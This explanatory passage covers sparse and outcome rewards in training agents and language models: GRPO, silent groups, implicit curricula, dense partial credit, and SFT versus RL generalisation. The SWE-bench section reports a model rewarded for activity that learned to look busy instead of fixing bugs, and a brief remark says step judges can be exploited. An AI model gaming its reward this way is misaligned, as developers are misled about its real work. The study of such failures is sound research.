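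When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models, at 0.50%, and the other three scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. The models were evidently failing many of the tutorial levels or getting through them very slowly.

### An agent that learned what it could click

A small learning agent called StochasticGoose had apparently done much better the year before. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that it won a competition with three hidden games, scoring 12.58%. It completed 18 levels and used about 256,000 actions.

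StochasticGoose uses reinforcement learning to predict which actions will change the picture, and it tries those actions more often. In one game, it clicked nearly 350 times without any effect before it learned which objects responded. Learning from changes in the picture gives it frequent feedback in a game that otherwise offers very little, similar to RIDE's bonus for actions that change something. The feedback helps it avoid useless clicks, but doesn't show whether a change brings the end of the level closer.

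The 12.58% is not comparable with the 0.50%. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledged that random search could solve some of the preview games, and it designed the later games to resist random search. Its 2026 paper repeats StochasticGoose's preview score but does not give a score for it on the full benchmark.

Software written for a few games also transferred poorly to others. Researchers designed it to help language models play three of the public games, and the ARC Prize Foundation then tested it on the rest. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it.

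A team at Duke University built the software in that comparison. It lets the model run Python code to look up its earlier moves, because a running record of 64-by-64 grids soon becomes too long for a model to take in at once. A model using it solved all three games the team had worked with, in about as many actions as people need. A system from Symbolica AI also solved all three. In that system, a coordinating model reads short summaries from the models that play.

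Neither system added feedback to the games, so a sparse signal alone can't explain why models failed without the systems' help. Part of the difficulty was apparently keeping track of what had already happened, although the ARC Prize Foundation also credits strategies that the researchers built in. The scores don't show how much the missing feedback hurts performance, because the games also withhold the rules and the goal, and every model faces the same conditions. They also don't show whether sparse rewards in training helped or hurt, since the models differ in far more than their training rewards. Adding only a progress bar to the same games would at least measure how much the missing feedback hurts performance during play.

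## Outcome rewards in the training of language models

Better evidence on training rewards comes from researchers who train language models themselves and vary the conditions. Most of them use outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the final result passes a check, such as matching the known answer to a maths problem. Such a reward is as sparse as one for finding a maze's exit, but a language model has already learned from a large amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it can often solve some of its training problems from the start. A robot arm that starts by moving at random may never touch its target.

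### Eight attempts at one problem

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is an action, and one complete answer is a rollout. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, trains a model as follows:

1. The model writes N answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
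4. It makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

The number from the third step is the answer's advantage:

A_i = (R_i − average of R) / standard deviation of R

If two of eight answers are right in GRPO, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65 and the others −0.38. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If the model makes a pointless detour and still reaches the right result, the detour is reinforced too.

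Developers could instead score each step of the reasoning, but they would need a judge that can recognise a good step. Checking only the final answer takes little work, needs no human ratings, and lets the model reach the answer by any method. Bamba, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *XRPO* that existing methods for scoring steps often require many extra rollouts and still rely on coarse rules of thumb. A step-by-step judge also gives the model something new to exploit, as the targets did in the boat race.

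### When every answer gets the same score

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each independent attempt. All N answers are right with probability p^N, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. In both cases every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update. The probability of such a silent group is therefore

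p^N + (1 − p)^N.

| Chance of solving the problem | Silent groups, N = 8 | Silent groups, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 97% |

A model that solves familiar problems half the time learns from 99% of its groups of eight answers. If it moves to unfamiliar problems and solves them 1% of the time, it learns from only 8% of groups. Larger groups help, but going from 8 to 32 answers takes about four times as much computation and still leaves 72% of groups without a training signal. The formula is symmetric, so problems that the model solves 99% of the time produce just as many groups without a signal, though the model has little left to learn from those problems.

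An average success rate can hide how little training signal a model gets. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, about a third of its groups of eight attempts contain a success. If it always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, its average is also 5%, but no group provides a training signal because all eight attempts get the same reward.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples more problems to replace them. Bamba and colleagues object that this removes the hard problems a model most needs to learn. When all answers to a problem fail, their method finds similar problems that the model has already solved and adds those solutions to the prompt. In a preliminary test with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, such examples raised accuracy on a set of training problems from 37.7% to 41.5%. The model solved 15% to 20%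 of the problems on which it had previously scored zero.

The model might have solved some of those problems with more ordinary attempts, since a problem with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a one-in-three chance of being solved in the next eight. The method also needs solved problems that resemble the unsolved one, so it can help a model solve more problems within a subject but may not help with a wholly unfamiliar kind of task.

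### From short problems to long ones

Easier problems in the same training set can also make hard ones learnable. Zhang and colleagues (2025; unrelated to the StarCraft experiments described earlier) found that outcome rewards help most on problems just beyond what a model can already do, at its "edge of competence". Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain how training can stay near that edge without anyone ordering the problems by difficulty.

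In one puzzle used to study outcome rewards, a model receives a starting state and L instructions, carries them out in order, and earns a reward of 1 if its final state is right. The model is a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It can already carry out any single instruction, and training changes only how it picks which instruction to carry out at each step.

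A simplified calculation shows the idea. If the model gets each step right with probability q and lucky guesses don't count, it solves a share q^L of the problems:

| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 64% |

At first the model can learn only from the five-step problems. Practice on them improves the individual steps, and by the time q reaches 90%, the model solves a fifth of the 15-step problems. It then learns mostly from those, and later the 45-step problems become learnable too. Huang and colleagues call this progression an implicit curriculum.

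Large jumps in length interrupt it. In this simplified notation, the learning signal from problems of length L is proportional to

q^L (1 − q).

For long problems, the first factor stays tiny until the model performs each step almost perfectly. By then the second factor is tiny for the short problems, so they hardly improve the model further. If the next problems are only a few times longer, the signals from the two lengths overlap. In their full analysis, Huang and colleagues also account for each step being harder in a longer problem, because the model has more instructions to choose from.

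They prove the following about their one-layer model:

- Outcome rewards are enough to learn problems up to a critical length.
- On problems more than twice that length, the initial learning signal shrinks exponentially as the length grows.
- Supervised training that shows the correct state after every step gets past this barrier.
- In a mixture of lengths, progress passes smoothly from one length to the next if each is at most a fixed multiple of the one before. If the multiple grows with the size of the puzzle, the model goes through a long plateau before each sudden improvement.

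The plateau in the last theorem is long but finite, and a training run can easily end before the plateau does. When Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer on a mixture of 5-step and 35-step puzzles, its reward on the 35-step puzzles stayed near zero throughout. When they used puzzles of 5, 15 and 45 steps, the transformer progressed from each length to the next.

They also tested two real language models on multiplying pairs of N-digit numbers, with eight rollouts per problem and 1,000 updates. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, the reward was too sparse and its accuracy stayed at zero to the end. A model with 4 billion parameters learned from four-digit, five-digit or six-digit numbers alone, and its skill carried over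 to numbers with up to nine digits.

The mixtures behaved largely as the theory predicts. For the smaller model, Huang and colleagues compared a mixture of all lengths from three to nine digits with one of only three, six and nine. For the larger model, they compared lengths of 4, 6 and 10 with lengths of 4, 10 and 18. The closely spaced mixtures led to steady progress from easy to hard problems. With the wide gaps, success on the hardest length stayed at zero. The larger model's wide mixture also contained much harder problems, so the gaps may not be the only reason for its failure. The smaller model's two mixtures both had a maximum length of nine digits, and the one with gaps devoted a third of its problems to that length instead of a seventh.

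Multiplying numbers with more digits takes more steps but uses the same skills. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems can differ from easy ones in other ways, such as requiring a rare skill or appearing in a very different context. Problems in an unfamiliar environment often differ in both ways, so a smooth range of problem lengths may not help there.

### Repairing software with few successes

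Attempts to fix software bugs are long and rarely succeed. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, describes a series of runs on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from software projects. The runs trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 280 bugs. In each attempt, the model explored a project's code, issued commands and tried to repair the bug.

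In the first run, the model earned a reward only for passing tests. Within about 30 updates it had become almost deterministic, and its answers had shrunk to around four tokens. Verma then tried five revised versions, which among other things kept the model's choices more varied and added rewards for actions such as running commands and changing the code.

The final version was stable but didn't learn. When Verma stopped it after 146 updates, only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The average reward was 0.181, slightly below the 0.196 at update 16, and the highest rewards came from the same bugs as before.

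Learning would still be possible at a 5% pass rate if the passes were spread evenly over all the bugs, because about a third of groups of eight attempts would then contain at least one pass. The recurring high scores suggest that the passes instead came from a few easier bugs and that most of the others never produced one.

The test reward had been too rare, but by this stage points for activity meant the reward was no longer sparse. These points prevented silent groups, but Verma concludes that they taught the model to look busy instead of repairing the bug. Verma also blames the model's limited ability and the small number of bugs. The runs don't show how much each cause contributed. Verma recommends changing one thing at a time, but the last version changed five settings at once.

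Long attempts also make credit assignment harder. Suppose a web-search agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts overall, in 80% of those with a useful first search, and in 5% of those with a useless one. If its first search is useless but it then guesses the right answer, GRPO reinforces the search along with the guess. PPO's critic can learn how much each search changes the chance of success, so PPO can give the useless search less credit.

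Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Outcomes to Actions* that GRPO became unstable as the number of turns increased, while PPO remained stable but learned more slowly because its critic needed time to become accurate. To get informative feedback on single actions without a critic, they compare the actions of all attempts with those of successful ones. They treat actions with the same meaning as similar, even when the wording differs. They report that this makes training on long tasks more stable.

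### Partial credit for a rare answer

A denser reward can work much better than Verma's if it measures real progress. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this on a single problem from AIME, an American maths competition for school students. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 for which

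12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

The left side factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). One factor is zero for 67 pairs and the other for 51. Both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

The sparse reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. For the dense reward, a second language model read the reasoning and gave partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate results in the known solution. Clay and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one they had first trained on the right answer, and one they had first trained to avoid it. The table shows how often each was right in 128 attempts.

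| Version | Before reinforcement learning | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jump to 92.2% shows that the sparse reward, not the model's capacity, limited the original version. Clay and colleagues also conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows. The table supports this less well, because a model that succeeds once in 26 attempts already shows the behaviour occasionally. In the last row, where the right answer had become very rare, the dense reward produced no correct answers either, although the model earned more and more partial credit.

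In a second task, models had to produce an exact film quote, and the dense reward measured how many characters they would have to change to get it right. The initial success rate was lower in this task, with Qwen3-1.7B producing the quote in 0.48% of attempts. Training with the sparse reward raised this to 10.0% according to the table of results, though the text describes this run as a complete failure. Training with the dense reward raised it to almost 50%.

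The initial success rate alone doesn't determine whether a sparse reward works. With the sparse reward, another model, Qwen2-7B, rose from 3.5% to 99.9% success on the quote, while success on the maths problem started at 3.9% and stalled at 10.2%. The tasks and models differ too much to say why the results were so different.

In both tasks, Clay and colleagues trained and tested on the same target, and their dense rewards required knowing it in advance. The experiments show how to overcome a shortage of successes when the solution is already known, but not whether the model could then solve a different problem.

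### Changing the rules after training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares how models trained by reinforcement learning from outcome rewards and models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) perform on changed tasks. In SFT, a model learns to reproduce example answers token by token.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt stated the new rules each time. Both tasks came in versions with and without images.

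All the models were versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and started with some fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues then continued with either more fine-tuning or PPO. The table shows success under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
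| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Fine-tuning worsened all four results, one of them severely. Reinforcement learning improved them all, though the card game results rose by only about three points. The navigation figures measure accuracy on single steps, so even at 91.8% a model would complete only about 43% of ten-step routes if its errors were independent.

The models in the reinforcement learning runs could also revise an answer after a program checked it and returned written feedback. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more of these revisions improved generalisation. Some of the robustness may therefore come from practice at correcting mistakes.

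In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure of fine-tuning in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In one experiment to test why it happens, they prompted the fine-tuned models to use numbers for the four directions, but the program accepted only the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right". The models did about as well as they had in training. They could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instructions. The instructions in their training data had never varied.

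Lin and colleagues replaced the four direction words with random words in each training example and defined those words in the prompt. Models trained this way handled new instructions. They also trained models on examples with written-out reasoning to prepare them for harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning in their tests.

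This is a strong objection to the idea that fine-tuning can only memorise. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because the written-out reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They kept only its correct answers, so the fine-tuning data already depended on an outcome check.

Two later papers also focus on the training data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves for a highly simplified model that reinforcement learning generalises to any new mix of solution methods. It proves this for fine-tuning only for methods that each make up at least 1/log K of the training examples, where K is the number of possible methods. At most log K methods can meet that threshold at once. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has an advantage in models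 that process images, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to close the gap.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of sparse rewards. Fine-tuning gives feedback on every token, but it also trains the model on answers someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. Lin and colleagues cite work by Huan and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that models stay closer to their original behaviour under reinforcement learning and forget less. That could explain Chu and colleagues' results even if sparse rewards gave no benefit.

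A direct test would train models on their own answers with either outcome rewards or step rewards, then change the rules. Singh and colleagues' experiment with command-line agents comes closest. In that experiment, changing the training tasks helped far more than adding rewards.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

If outcome rewards mostly make a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally, training will help little with tasks it never gets right. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

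Suppose a model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Its average success on the first attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only A. Yue and colleagues reported this kind of pattern in 2025, when they found that trained models did better with few attempts but the original models caught up as the number of attempts grew.

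Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, trace part of the loss to the size of the groups. Let μ be the chance that an answer is right and τ the chance that it is right by some rare method. The probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers but no example of the rare method is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability μ = 50%, and answers it correctly by a rare method with probability τ = 5%. The chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, but no correct answer by the rare method, is then 45% for groups of 2, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. In these cases, GRPO strengthens the common method and can draw probability away from the rare one. Very small groups often change little because all their answers get the same reward, while large groups usually include the rare method.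 Groups of eight, a common choice, usually produce an update but often omit the rare method.

Their experiments fit this account. Training with groups of eight rather than two improved first attempts on a maths test but lowered pass@256. The same happened on IFEval, which tests instruction following and was unlike the training problems. A model may need its rare methods most on such unfamiliar tasks.

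To counter the narrowing, Plyusov and colleagues multiply each advantage by (1 − X/N)^γ, where X of the group's N answers are correct and γ sets the strength. With γ = 1, a group with seven correct answers out of eight keeps an eighth of its weight, and a group with one keeps seven-eighths. For Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, this raised average pass@256 on maths from 64.1% to 70.3% without extra compute, and it also helped on unfamiliar tasks. At least part of the narrowing therefore comes from the algorithm and could be avoided with the same outcome reward.

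Experiments with random rewards suggest that some gains from training involve no new ability. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models specialised in maths improved on a standard test even when trained with random rewards. Wu and colleagues suspected that these models had already seen the test problems and that training had merely brought out memorised answers. Chen and colleagues then found similar gains in other model families, which memorised answers alone can't easily explain. Oertell and colleagues, however, found no consistent gains from random rewards.

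Clay and colleagues found that the range of training problems matters. Random rewards on a narrow set of maths problems improved a Qwen model that was already good at maths, but cut another model's score on simple word problems from 86% to about 32%. Researchers should therefore also train a copy of the model with random rewards before crediting an improvement to correct ones.

Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues, both cited by Plyusov and colleagues, argue instead that long or carefully scaled training extends what a model can solve. Clay and colleagues also present their 92.2% on the AIME problem as evidence of new abilities. The result does not show new abilities by the pass@k measure, because a model that is right 3.9% of the time has an over 99% chance of finding the answer at least once in 128 attempts.

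Huang and colleagues' multiplication results are more suggestive. Models trained on four- to six-digit numbers also got better at multiplying longer ones, and training on a mixture of closely spaced lengths raised success on the hardest length above zero. The models may have learned to chain familiar steps together for longer than before, which could be called either a new ability or an improvement in an existing one. Measuring how often the models get such products right in thousands of attempts before this training would show how much of that success they could already achieve.
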